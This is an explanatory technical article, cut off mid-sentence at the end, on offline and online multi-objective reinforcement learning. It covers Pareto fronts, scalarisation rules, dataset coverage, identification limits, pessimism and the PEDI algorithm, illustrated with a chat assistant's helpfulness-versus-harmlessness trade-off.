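# Offline and online multi-objective policy learning: what a fixed dataset can and cannot identify about trade-offs

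## Objectives, policies and two ways of getting data

Multi-objective policy learning is a branch of reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to make decisions from the scores its decisions earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single score, while multi-objective learning uses several, which often conflict. For example, a medical treatment should be effective and have few side effects, and a reservoir should hold enough water for irrigation without flooding the people who live on its shores. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give both examples in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* and argue that most real decision problems are multi-objective.

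Developers of a chat assistant want its answers to be both helpful and harmless. If someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a full answer helps a careful parent but may also help a person who means harm. A refusal does no harm but doesn't help the parent. Partial answers lie in between, and the developers need to find out which compromises are achievable before they can choose one.

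A system can get data in two ways. In online learning, it tries actions and observes the results. In offline learning, it uses a dataset collected beforehand and runs no further trials. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the appeal of offline learning. When patients or users are part of the environment, an accurate simulator is hard to build, and a learner's poor early choices affect real people. Logs of normal operation already exist, and collecting them didn't require anyone to change a decision. However, these logs cover only the actions that were tried during collection.

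### Policies, value vectors and the Pareto front

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, possibly at random. For the chat assistant the situation is a prompt and the action is a response, so a language model is itself a policy: it gives every possible response some probability. An objective is one of the quantities that the designers want to be large, and each objective has its own score. The value vector of a policy π is the list of its expected scores,

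$$V(\pi) = (V_1(\pi), \dots, V_m(\pi)),$$

with one entry for each of the *m* objectives.

A single score ranks all policies from worst to best, but value vectors can leave some policies unranked relative to each other. For example, three policies for the assistant might have value vectors that give helpfulness and then harmlessness, each scored from 0 to 1. A frank policy that answers everything has (0.9, 0.1), a guarded policy that refuses anything doubtful has (0.1, 0.9), and a partial policy that gives half-answers with warnings has (0.4, 0.4). None of these policies scores higher than another on both objectives.

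*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the value vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. The front's location is a matter of fact, though the data may not be enough to determine it. Choosing a point on the front requires a judgement about how much each objective matters, which data on outcomes cannot settle.

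### Turning several scores into one

A weighting is a list of nonnegative numbers *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ that add up to 1 and determine how much each objective counts. Many papers call these numbers a "preference", which is easy to confuse with the judgements people make when they compare two responses.

The most common way to use a weighting is the weighted sum:

$$S_w(\pi) = \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi).$$

The designer picks the policy with the largest weighted sum, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single score. But no weighting selects the partial policy, although neither of the other two policies dominates it. If helpfulness has weight *w*, the frank policy scores 0.1 + 0.8*w* and the guarded policy scores 0.9 − 0.8*w*. The larger of these is always at least 0.5, while the partial policy scores 0.4 whatever the weighting.

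On a graph with helpfulness along one axis and harmlessness along the other, the partial policy lies below the straight line that joins the frank and guarded policies. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right-hand corner, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches a point. The ruler always touches another policy before it reaches the partial one, so no choice of weights selects the partial policy.

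The Tchebycheff rule can. It starts from the ideal point *z*, the list of the best attainable scores on each objective taken separately, and measures how far a policy falls short of it. In the form that Cheng, Lai and colleagues, in *Offline Multi-Objective Bandits*, use, the quantity to minimise is the largest weighted shortfall:

$$T_w(\pi) = \max_i \; w_i \,\bigl(z_i - V_i(\pi)\bigr).$$

In the example the ideal point is (0.9, 0.9), which no single policy attains. With equal weights, the frank and guarded policies each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The partial policy's is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Tchebycheff rule selects it. Qiu and colleagues prove that as the weighting varies, the rule reaches every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the front is dented.

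The rule has two weaknesses. First, it considers only the largest shortfall, so it can leave a tie between a Pareto-optimal policy and one that matches it on the worst objective but does worse elsewhere. A smoothed version, which Qiu and colleagues also analyse, distinguishes such policies better. Second, the rule needs an ideal point, which has to be known or estimated. In experiments for *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take a weighting as an input, the smoothed rule was the most robust on badly dented fronts, but the environment did not supply the ideal point, so the experimenters had to use a moving estimate. Estimating the ideal point is harder with a fixed dataset, because the best attainable harmlessness score may belong to a response that was never logged.

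### Filling the dent by tossing a coin

So far, the assistant has had to follow one of the three policies. Suppose instead that it tosses a fair coin at the start of each conversation and follows the frank policy on heads and the guarded policy on tails. The value vector of such a mixture is the average of its members' value vectors, weighted by their probabilities, which here is (0.5, 0.5). This is better than the partial policy on both objectives, so the partial policy is no longer on the front. Changing the coin's odds gives every point on the straight line between the frank and guarded policies.

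The same is true in general. Qiu and colleagues show that the value vectors of all randomised policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Maximising weighted sums with all weights positive therefore finds all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others.

The Tchebycheff rule keeps one advantage even here, because it lets a developer adjust the compromise gradually. At equal weights, every mixture of the frank and guarded policies has the same weighted sum, 0.5, so the sum does not distinguish between them. At any other weights, maximizing the sum selects one of the two extremes, so moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the choice from the guarded policy to the frank one. Under the Tchebycheff rule, a weight of *w* on helpfulness selects the mixture whose helpfulness is 0.1 + 0.8*w*.

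Choosing between policies by coin toss is not always acceptable. The average outcome suits a developer who adds up millions of conversations, but a single user gets only one result and may have needed the other. Hayes and colleagues argue that nobody should consider a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the gates and flooding the town below, however good its other outcomes. They also expect that patients would object to a random choice of medicine. They distinguish scoring the average outcome, which suits repeated use, from averaging the scores of single outcomes, which suits a decision that someone faces once. The two calculations agree for weighted sums but can recommend different policies for curved rules such as Tchebycheff's. Where randomising is ruled out, the trade-off curve can again have dents, and a weighted sum may miss a compromise there that somebody would have wanted.

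### Three kinds of fixed dataset

Fixed datasets differ in what they record about each objective, and the most informative kind is a log with a score for every objective. In the format Cheng and colleagues describe, each entry holds the situation, the action taken, and a list of scores for that action. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, built a large example from simulated robots, with 1.8 million recorded runs and separate scores for aims such as speed and saving energy. For the chat assistant, an entry would hold a prompt, the response the assistant sent, and separate marks for that response's helpfulness and harmlessness. The log would have no marks for other responses the assistant might have sent.

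Helpfulness can't be measured directly, though, and people often find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one. So developers of language models rely heavily on preference labels, which are judgements that one of two responses is better. Some datasets label each objective separately. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In red-teaming tasks, where they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later project that used comparisons of this kind, confirms that the helpfulness and harmlessness data were collected separately. A typical pair therefore has a label for helpfulness or for harmlessness,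 and no label shows whether a gain on one is worth a loss on the other.

Other datasets have one overall label for each pair of responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual format, in which each entry has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of such labels, treats them as noisy signs of a single hidden score. The labeller has already applied some weighting to the objectives, but the dataset records only the resulting choice. If a labeller preferred the guarded answer about household cleaners, the dataset does not record whether it seemed safer or simply clearer.

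### Coverage

The behaviour policy is whatever produced the dataset: one policy, or a mixture of people and systems. Everything that can be learned offline about some other policy depends on how the two overlap. Coverage is how often the dataset contains the actions that the other policy would take, in the situations it would reach. The coverage coefficient puts a number on it:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \; \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

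Here *d*^π(*s*,*a*) is how often policy π would reach situation *s* and take action *a*, and *d*^D(*s*,*a*) is how often that combination occurs in the dataset. By convention, zero divided by zero is zero, and any positive number divided by zero is infinite. If the prompts come from the same distribution for both policies, the ratio reduces to the probability that the new policy gives a response divided by the probability that the behaviour policy gave it.

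If the old assistant answered the question about cleaners with a half-answer one time in fifty, and a new policy would always do so, the coefficient is at least 50. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows how the coefficient affects learning in the simplest setting, with one situation and several actions. A cautious learner's expected loss against the best action is at most of order √(*C*/*N*), up to a logarithmic factor, where *C* is the coefficient of the best action and *N* is the number of entries. If *C* is fifty times larger, the same guarantee therefore requires about fifty times as much data.

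Single-policy coverage means the dataset covers one policy, usually the best one for a given weighting. Global coverage means it covers every policy, so even the largest coefficient is bounded. Researchers call a dataset with global coverage exploratory.

Global coverage is hard to achieve. With *K* actions in a single situation, the smallest possible coefficient is *K*, which a data collector gets by choosing among the actions evenly. The problem is much worse when decisions follow one another. Jiang and Xie consider a tree in which every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, and show that no dataset can bring the largest coefficient below the number of paths. Ten options at each of six steps make a million paths. For language models, Song and colleagues note that global coverage holds if the behaviour policy gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/*C*. Since probabilities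 add up to one, *C* must then be at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is enormous.

With several objectives, single-policy coverage may not be enough. A dataset that covers the best policy for a developer who cares only about helpfulness can be useless to one who cares mostly about harmlessness. Cheng and colleagues, who want to recover the whole front, make the intermediate assumption that the dataset covers the best policy for every weighting but not necessarily the bad policies. Zhu and colleagues point out that coverage in this setting depends on both the behaviour policy and the spread of weightings it served. A large, high-quality log from an assistant tuned only to be helpful could still leave the harmless end of the front uncovered.

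### What data can identify

Data identify a quantity if it has the same value in every possible world that would produce those data. This depends on the kind of data, not the amount. Suppose the assistant's logs contain only full answers and refusals. In one possible world, half-answers please everybody. In another, they annoy the parent and still help the person who means harm. Both worlds would produce the same logs, however many we collected, so the logs do not identify the value of a half-answer.

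An infinite coverage coefficient is a sign of this but not proof, because assumptions can sometimes connect untried actions to tried ones. If scores depend linearly on a few known features of an action, the data need only vary enough along those features, and Jiang and Xie show that error bounds can then stay finite even when the raw coefficient is infinite. The linearity assumption may be reasonable, but the dataset cannot be used to check it directly at actions that nobody tried.

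A dataset can be too small even when the coefficient is finite. Importance sampling, a standard method, estimates a new policy's value by reweighting logged runs according to how likely the new policy was to produce them. If the logged actions were chosen by tossing a coin between two options at each step, and the new policy always takes the same action, only about one run in a million agrees with the new policy for twenty steps. The new policy's value is identified, but importance sampling cannot usefully estimate it from a thousand runs. Methods that take advantage of many runs passing through the same situations can do far better.

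So a learner needs a rule for handling actions with little data. Choosing the action with the highest observed average works poorly. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example in which a good action always scores one half, while worse actions score 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the worse actions appears in the dataset only once and happens to score 1, it will have the highest observed average, so the learner will choose it.

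A pessimistic learner scores each option by its lowest plausible value given the data, so an option with one lucky result ranks below an option with thousands of decent ones. Pessimism is the usual rule offline because it can make single-policy coverage sufficient in place of global coverage, meaning that the learner does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. An optimistic learner scores each option by its highest plausible value, so it tries uncertain options. This makes sense online, where trying a bad option soon reveals that it is bad.

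### Three meanings of "online"

Papers on language models often use "online" for training in which people provide no new judgments. Developers collect preference labels once and use them to train a reward model, which learns to score responses. The language model then generates new responses during training and the reward model scores them, so every score derives from the original labels. Song and colleagues use "online" in this sense.

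Such training adds no new information about what people value. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. If the old labels led the reward model to score flattery as helpfulness, it will also give high scores to new flattering responses, however many are generated.

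Online training often works better than offline training even when both rely on the same preference labels, which is puzzling. Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, with exact optimisation and equally expressive reward models and policies, both methods produce the same policy. The best-supported explanation they find is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Online training first learns a fairly simple reward model from the labels, and then has to search only among the policies that score well on it. Song and colleagues have a different explanation. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from the reference policy, which is the language model before preference training, and the usual way of measuring that drift requires samples from the current model. In both explanations, fresh samples help training make better use of the existing labels.

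"Online" can also mean fresh samples with fresh labels. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes such a loop. In each round, the current model writes two answers to a new prompt, a labeller picks the better one, the pair joins a growing dataset, and the reward model learns from the enlarged set. Labellers now see the flattery and can mark it down. The dataset can also gain kinds of response that the original behaviour policy never gave. The information in fresh labels still depends on what labellers are asked, and a fresh overall label mixes helpfulness with harmlessness just as an old one did.

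The oldest meaning of "online" is acting in a real environment and observing what follows. A robot takes a step, or a doctor gives a drug, and the result is a new measurement on each objective. The action also changes the situation for the next decision, so the learner meets new situations as well as new scores. This is the most direct way to fill a gap in a dataset, but it is also the one that can hurt people. A dose may be missing from hospital records because the doctors thought it was dangerous.

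## A worked example with one option never tried

Suppose the chat assistant can answer the question about household cleaners in three ways. Response A is a full answer. Response B is a refusal that gives the number of a poison helpline. Response C lists the pairs of products to keep apart but doesn't explain what mixing them produces. Each response has a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score between 0 and 1. The log contains many uses of A, with average scores of (0.9, 0.2), and many uses of B, with average scores of (0.3, 0.9). It contains no uses of C.

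Suppose also that the log is so large that the averages for A and B have no sampling error. The remaining gap is the kind that the economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls an identification problem.

### Two worlds with the same log

C might be good, with scores of (0.7, 0.7), or bad, with scores of (0.1, 0.1). The log is the same in both cases.

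If helpfulness has weight *w* and harmlessness has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are:

| Response | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2 + 0.7*w* |
| B | 0.9 − 0.6*w* |
| C, if good | 0.7 |
| C, if bad | 0.1 |

If C is good, it beats B when *w* is above 1/3 and beats A when *w* is below 5/7, so it is the best response for every weight in between. If C is bad, it is never the best response, and the developer should choose B for weights below 7/13 (about 0.54) and A for weights above that. At equal weights, the developer should therefore choose C if it is good and B if C is bad, but the log contains no evidence about which is the case.

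We can't tell from the log whether its coverage is good enough. It meets Cheng and colleagues' condition for recovering the whole front if C is bad, but not if C is good.

### Bounds on the front

The log identifies some achievable compromises. The assistant can send A with any probability and B otherwise, so it can reach every point on the straight line from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.9). Sending each half the time gives (0.6, 0.55). C lies above this line if seven times its helpfulness plus six times its harmlessness is more than 7.5. If C's two scores are equal, each must be above about 0.58.

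Without further assumptions, C could be anywhere from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The largest achievable weighted sum therefore lies between the better of A and B and a perfect score:

$$\max(0.2 + 0.7w,\; 0.9 - 0.6w) \;\le\; \max_\pi S_w(\pi) \;\le\; 1.$$

At equal weights the range is from 0.6 to 1.

The bounds are tighter for policies that use C only occasionally. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part from logged actions, which the data identify, and a part from actions the old policy never took, which only assumptions can bound. If a policy sends B nine times out of ten and C otherwise, then at equal weights B contributes 0.54 and C contributes between 0 and 0.1, so the policy's value is between 0.54 and 0.64.

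The line from A to B is a lower limit for the front and may not be part of it. If C is good, A and B are still Pareto-optimal, but no coin toss between them is. A fair coin, for example, scores (0.6, 0.55), which is worse than C's (0.7, 0.7) on both objectives. If C is perfect, A and B aren't Pareto-optimal either. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe membership of a frontier as "relational", because it depends on the alternatives as well as on the option itself. Here the log identifies A's scores exactly, but not whether A is Pareto-optimal.

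### What each choice can cost

At equal weights, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.6, so the choice is between B and C. The developer loses 0.4 by sending B if C would have scored 1, and loses 0.6 by sending C if it scores 0. Decision theorists use "regret" to mean this shortfall from the best available choice. B has the smaller worst-case regret. It also has the higher guaranteed score, so a pessimistic learner would choose it too.

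A developer who can send different responses to different users could send C to only a fraction *q* of them. The regret is then 0.6*q* if C is worthless and 0.4(1 − *q*) if C is perfect. The two are equal when *q* is 0.4, which makes the worst-case regret 0.24. Manski's formula for dividing a population between two uncertain treatments gives the same split. But this split would send an untested answer about toxic gases to 40% of users, which many developers would refuse to do whatever the average regret.

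A developer with a firm opinion about C could use that instead. If the only possibilities are the good C and the bad C, and the developer gives the good one probability *p*, then C's expected score is 0.1 + 0.6*p*. This is higher than B's 0.6 only if *p* is more than 5/6. The developer has to get *p* from somewhere other than the log. Still, ignoring reasonable beliefs can increase regret. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) gives examples in which choosing the highest expected score has far lower average regret than choosing the highest lower bound.

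The cautious choice also does not correct itself. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) considers a cautious learner that starts with a log and then keeps acting. In the worst case, the option missing from the log is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. The learner never tries the missing option, although it could, so it loses 1 in every round.

### How many trials of C are enough

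Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a number. For *n* independent trials with scores between 0 and 1, it limits the chance that the observed average misses the true average by ε or more:

$$P(|\text{observed} - \text{true}| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

C has two scores, and the chance that at least one of them misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, which doubles the right-hand side. For 95% confidence that both averages are within ε, it is enough that

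$$n \ge \frac{\ln 80}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.1, this gives 220 trials. Halving the error to 0.05 takes about four times as many, 877. With only ten trials, the error is about 0.47, so an observed average of 0.5 would be compatible with almost any true score. The number of trials needed also depends on what the developer is trying to find out. If the developer knew that C was either (0.7, 0.7) or (0.1, 0.1), an error below 0.3 would distinguish the two, which would take 25 trials.

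These numbers are on the high side. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, and that inequalities that also use their variance can be much tighter. If nearly everyone reacts to C the same way, fewer trials are needed.

Suppose the developer tries C on real users at equal weights. If C is bad, each trial loses 0.5 points compared with B, so 220 trials lose 110 points. If C is good, never trying it loses 0.1 points per conversation, or 110 points after 1,100 conversations. Judged on average scores alone, the trial is worthwhile for an assistant that has many conversations. But some of the points lost in the trial may represent an injury to someone. For a chat assistant, it is safer to have paid raters score 220 samples of C without sending any to users, though the result then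 depends on how well the raters guess what users would do.

### Why rarely tried options look too good

One lucky result can mislead a learner that picks the response with the highest average, and this becomes more likely as the number of rarely tried options grows. Suppose the log contains a hundred different half-answers, each used once, and each use has an independent 10% chance of succeeding on each objective. A half-answer then has a 1% chance of succeeding on both objectives and getting a perfect record. The chance that at least one of the hundred does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The learner would then choose that half-answer over B and lose 0.5 on average in every later conversation. If the log had ten uses of each half-answer, the chance that any of them would average more than B's 0.6 would be less than one in a million.

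Making the log larger doesn't help if the extra entries are all for the popular options. Chen and colleagues give an example with two options whose true averages are 1 and 0, and whose scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The worse option appears once in the log, and all the other entries are for the better option. The single score for the worse option has at least a 15% chance of being above 1, and the observed average of the better option has a 50% chance of being below 1. A learner that picks the option with the highest observed average therefore picks the worse one at least 7.5% of the time, however long the log is. This happens even though single-policy coverage is nearly perfect, since the better option makes up almost the whole log.

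The cause is selection. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest of many is likely to be high partly by luck, and luck has the most influence on options with few trials. *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces the name for this effect, the optimizer's curse, to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Remedies include pessimism and pulling noisy estimates towards the overall average.

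With several objectives, a single overrated option can hide many good ones. A half-answer with one lucky use has an estimated value vector of (1, 1), which appears to dominate both A and B, so the estimated front contains only that bad response. *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in engineering design, where models trained on old designs predict the scores of new ones. A few designs with badly wrong predictions eliminate most of the others, and the surviving set is unbalanced and biased towards the extremes of the front.

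An option with no trials has no average, so the software has to use a default. The formula in Chen and colleagues sets it to 0, which means C can never win. A default of 1 would make C win every time, but neither default is evidence about C.

### When the log covers the extremes but not the compromise

A compromise can be missing from a log even if every individual action is in it. Suppose a conversation has two turns, and in each turn the assistant can answer fully (*a*) or guardedly (*b*). Half the log comes from an assistant tuned for helpfulness, which always chose *a* then *a* and scored (0.9, 0.2) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The other half comes from an assistant tuned for harmlessness, which always chose *b* then *b* and scored (0.3, 0.9). If each policy is the best for its own objective, a developer who cares about only one objective has plenty of data on the right policy. But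 no conversation contains the compromise, *a* then *b*, which answers the first question fully and is guarded about the follow-up.

Whether the data identify the value of this compromise depends on how the first turn affects the second. Suppose first that the follow-up question and the user's reaction to the second answer are the same whatever the assistant said before, and that the log has separate scores for each turn:

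| Action | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (full answer) | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.0) |
| *b* (guarded answer) | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.5) |

Adding the first-turn scores for *a* to the second-turn scores for *b* gives (0.7, 0.7), so the log is enough to identify a good compromise that nobody tried. Each situation-action pair the compromise needs occurs in half the conversations, so the coverage coefficient is only 2.

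Now suppose the first answer does affect what happens next. A user who has just had a full answer may find a guarded reply more frustrating than a user who has had guarded replies from the start. The log contains no guarded reply after a full answer, so the coefficient is now infinite, and *a* then *b* could be (0.7, 0.7) or (0.1, 0.1), just like C. This is normally the case for language models, because the situation for each reply includes the whole conversation so far.

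### When some scores are missing

Suppose the developers had recorded harmlessness in the single-turn log only for B, perhaps because safety reviewers looked only at conversations in which the assistant declined to answer. A's helpfulness is still 0.9, but its harmlessness could be anything from 0 to 1, so its equal-weight score could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. The developers can no longer identify the line from A to B as achievable. They also can't tell from the log whether there is a trade-off between A and B, because A would dominate B if A's harmlessness were 0.9 or more. They can be sure that A is better than B if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6, but there is no weighting at which they can be sure that B is better.

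People often assume that scores are missing at random, meaning that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. The developers would then fill in A's harmlessness with 0.9, the average of the recorded scores, and conclude that the full answer is as safe as the refusal and three times as helpful, even though its true harmlessness is 0.2. Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible for data from passive observation, and here the reviewers chose which responses to score based on what kind of response each one was.

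Even a moderate share of missing scores can leave the choice between A and B undecided. Suppose the developers scored the harmlessness of 80% of the uses of A, with an average of 0.2. The unscored uses could all be 0 or all be 1, so the overall average lies between 0.16 and 0.36. At equal weights, A beats B if its harmlessness is above 0.3, so either could be better. A larger log with the same share of missing scores would not settle the question. If only 10% were missing, the range would be 0.18 to 0.28, and B would be the better choice.

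Liu and colleagues study the same difficulty in lending and bail decisions, where nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. They ask whether an existing decision rule could be on the front that trades accuracy against fairness. For yes-or-no outcomes, they assume the existing rule was right about every missing outcome. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, that holds whatever the missing outcomes were, so incomplete data can sometimes rule out an option for good. The data can't do so in the assistant's case, because B could be on the front if A's harmlessness is 0, and A could be if it is 1.

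### Assuming what C is like

Developers often train a model on the logged responses and use it to predict the scores of unlogged ones. Suppose a model places responses on a scale of guardedness, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5, and interpolates scores linearly. It predicts that C scores (0.6, 0.55). This prediction is too low on both objectives if C is in fact good, and far too high if C is in fact bad.

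In both worlds the prediction lies on the old line from A to B, at the same point as the fair coin. This holds whatever A and B score. The weighted sum at the midpoint is the average of the weighted sums at A and B, so it can't exceed the larger of them, and the model can never predict a better compromise. A developer who concluded from its predicted front that no better compromise existed would only be repeating the model's assumption.

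A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single prediction. Khan and colleagues assume that outcomes can't change too abruptly between similar people, and calculate the best and worst values that this allows. The same reasoning works along the scale of guardedness. Let *L* be the most that either score can change over a full unit of the scale. C is half a unit from both A and B, so each of its scores must be within *L*/2 of the corresponding scores of A and B:

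| Limit *L* | Helpfulness of C | Harmlessness of C | Equal-weight score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.75 |
| 1.6 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 2.0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With a limit of 0.7, C can't beat B at equal weights. A limit of 1 allows the good C but rules out the bad one, and the most a developer can lose falls to 0.15 for refusing C and 0.2 for choosing it. With a limit of 1.6, the bad C is possible again. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

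The log can show that a limit is too strict but not that it is right. A and B differ by 0.7 in harmlessness, so any *L* below 0.7 is too strict. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in a test on yeast data with four possible actions. With 10,000 samples, the fitted outcomes always broke a limit of 1 and broke a limit of 2 about 90% of the time. They never broke a limit of 3, and the ranges computed with that limit contained the true value, to within 0.01, about 97% of the time. The researchers could check this because they knew the true outcomes of the actions they had hidden.

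A more flexible model could predict that C lies above the line, but it could also predict a compromise that doesn't exist. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which past treatments were assigned at random, the model predicts past outcomes accurately, and separate data are held out to check it. The model still predicts a large benefit from the treatment it ranks highest, but the true benefit is zero. The model has the wrong functional form, and its error is much larger for the selected treatment than for the historical data, where it looked accurate.

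## Two cautious algorithms for learning from logs: one trade-off or all of them

Pessimism keeps a learner away from options that look good only because the log contains few trials of them. It also gives a guarantee, and the argument for it is short. Suppose there is a single score, and for each action the learner has an estimate and a margin of error wide enough to contain the true score. The learner picks the action with the highest lower bound, which is the estimate minus the margin. This action's true score is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. The best action's lower bound is at most two margins below its true score. So the learner's loss satisfies

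$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \le 2\,b(a^*),$$

where *r* is the true score, *b* is the margin, *a*^\* is the best action and *â* is the one the learner picks.

The bound includes only the best action's margin, so the guarantee is no weaker when the log has almost no data on bad actions. The argument also works with any other action in place of the best one.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this reasoning to tasks with many steps. They split a learner's loss into three parts. The first, spurious correlation, is the loss from picking options that looked good by chance. The second, intrinsic uncertainty, is the loss from missing information about the best policy. The third comes from imperfect optimisation. Pessimism removes the spurious correlation but not the intrinsic uncertainty, which no algorithm can remove in the worst case.

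Pessimism isn't always the best rule, though. If the best action makes up more than half of the log, a learner can copy the most common action, and the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the size of the log. By Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula, if the best action makes up 80% of a 100-entry log, the expected loss is less than a billionth. But copying gives the same action for every weighting of the objectives, so it is little help to someone who wants to choose between compromises.

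Two algorithms apply pessimism to several objectives. Pessimistic Dual Iteration (PEDI) looks for the best policy for one stated trade-off in multi-step tasks with limits on what is acceptable. Offline Multi-Objective Bandits (OffMOB) looks for a policy for every weighting of the objectives, but only in single-step tasks.

### How PEDI works

*Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) motivates PEDI with the example of a home automation system. Some users care most about lighting and others about the indoor climate, but nobody wants the system to use too much energy or make the house extremely hot.

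PEDI works with costs, so lower numbers are better. Each step has several costs between 0 and 1, and a policy's value vector lists its expected total costs. The designer supplies a target set of acceptable cost lists and a function *g* that turns a cost list into one number to minimise, such as the sum of the costs or the largest of them. Among other conditions, *g* must be convex and must never fall when a cost rises, and any list with lower costs than an acceptable list must also be acceptable.

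Ordinary planning methods need costs that add up step by step, and a curved *g* or target set breaks this. PEDI therefore solves a series of simpler problems, each with a weighted sum of the costs. The weights in the current sum are called the direction. The loop works as follows:

1. From the log, estimate the costs of each action in each situation and the probabilities of the situations that could follow. Calculate margins of error for these estimates.
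2. Add the margins to the estimated costs as a penalty. Because these are costs, pessimism means adding the margin instead of subtracting it.
3. Plan backwards from the last step. In each situation, pick the action with the lowest weighted sum of penalised costs in the current direction.
4. Compare the resulting cost estimates with the target set and with *g*, and update the direction. A cost above its limit gets more weight in the next round, and a cost with room to spare gets less.

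The penalised estimate in the second step is

$$Q_h(s,a) = \hat c_h(s,a) + \hat P_h[V_{h+1}](s,a) + \Gamma_h(s,a) + \Gamma^{c}_h(s,a).$$

Here *ĉ* is the estimated immediate cost, the second term is the estimated cost of the remaining steps, and the two Γ terms are the margins for the transitions and the costs. PEDI caps each estimate at the largest possible cost. After *K* rounds it has *K* policies, and the final policy picks one of them at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

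For the two logged responses from the previous section, the developer might want the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm to at most 0.45. Scored on unhelpfulness and harm, where lower is better, the full answer A gets (0.1, 0.8) and the refusal B gets (0.7, 0.1). With one fixed limit, the loop only has to adjust a weight on harm. The planner picks the response with the lower sum of unhelpfulness and weighted harm, and the two sums are equal when the weight is 6/7.

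When the weight on harm is below that threshold, the planner picks A, whose harm is 0.35 over the limit, so the weight rises. Above the threshold, the planner picks B, whose harm is 0.35 under the limit, so the weight falls. With equal step sizes, the planner picks A and B about equally often. The final policy then has an average harm of 0.45 and an average unhelpfulness of 0.4, the best that any mixture of A and B can do within the limit. The untried response C is assigned the maximum harm and unhelpfulness, so the planner never picks it.

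This assumes that the costs of A and B are known exactly. If each estimate has a margin of 0.05, the loop uses costs of (0.15, 0.85) for A and (0.75, 0.15) for B, and sends A only 43% of the time. True harm is then 0.40 and true unhelpfulness is 0.44. The 0.05 safety margin on harm therefore reduces helpfulness by 0.04.

The limit applies only to the average harm over conversations, so Hayes and colleagues' objection to coin tosses applies here too. Whenever the assistant sends A, the expected harm is 0.8, far above the limit.

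### What PEDI guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove a bound on suboptimality, which is how much worse *g* is than under the best policy that meets the constraints. They also prove a bound on constraint violation, which is the distance from the policy's true cost list to the target set. With high probability, both hold at once:

$$\text{suboptimality} \le \varepsilon_K + U, \qquad \text{violation} \le \tfrac{2}{\rho}\,(\varepsilon_K + U).$$

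The term ε_K is the optimisation error. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, so a developer can reduce it by running more rounds, without any more data. The number ρ is at least 2 and is large when the constraints are barely achievable. The uncertainty *U* depends on the log:

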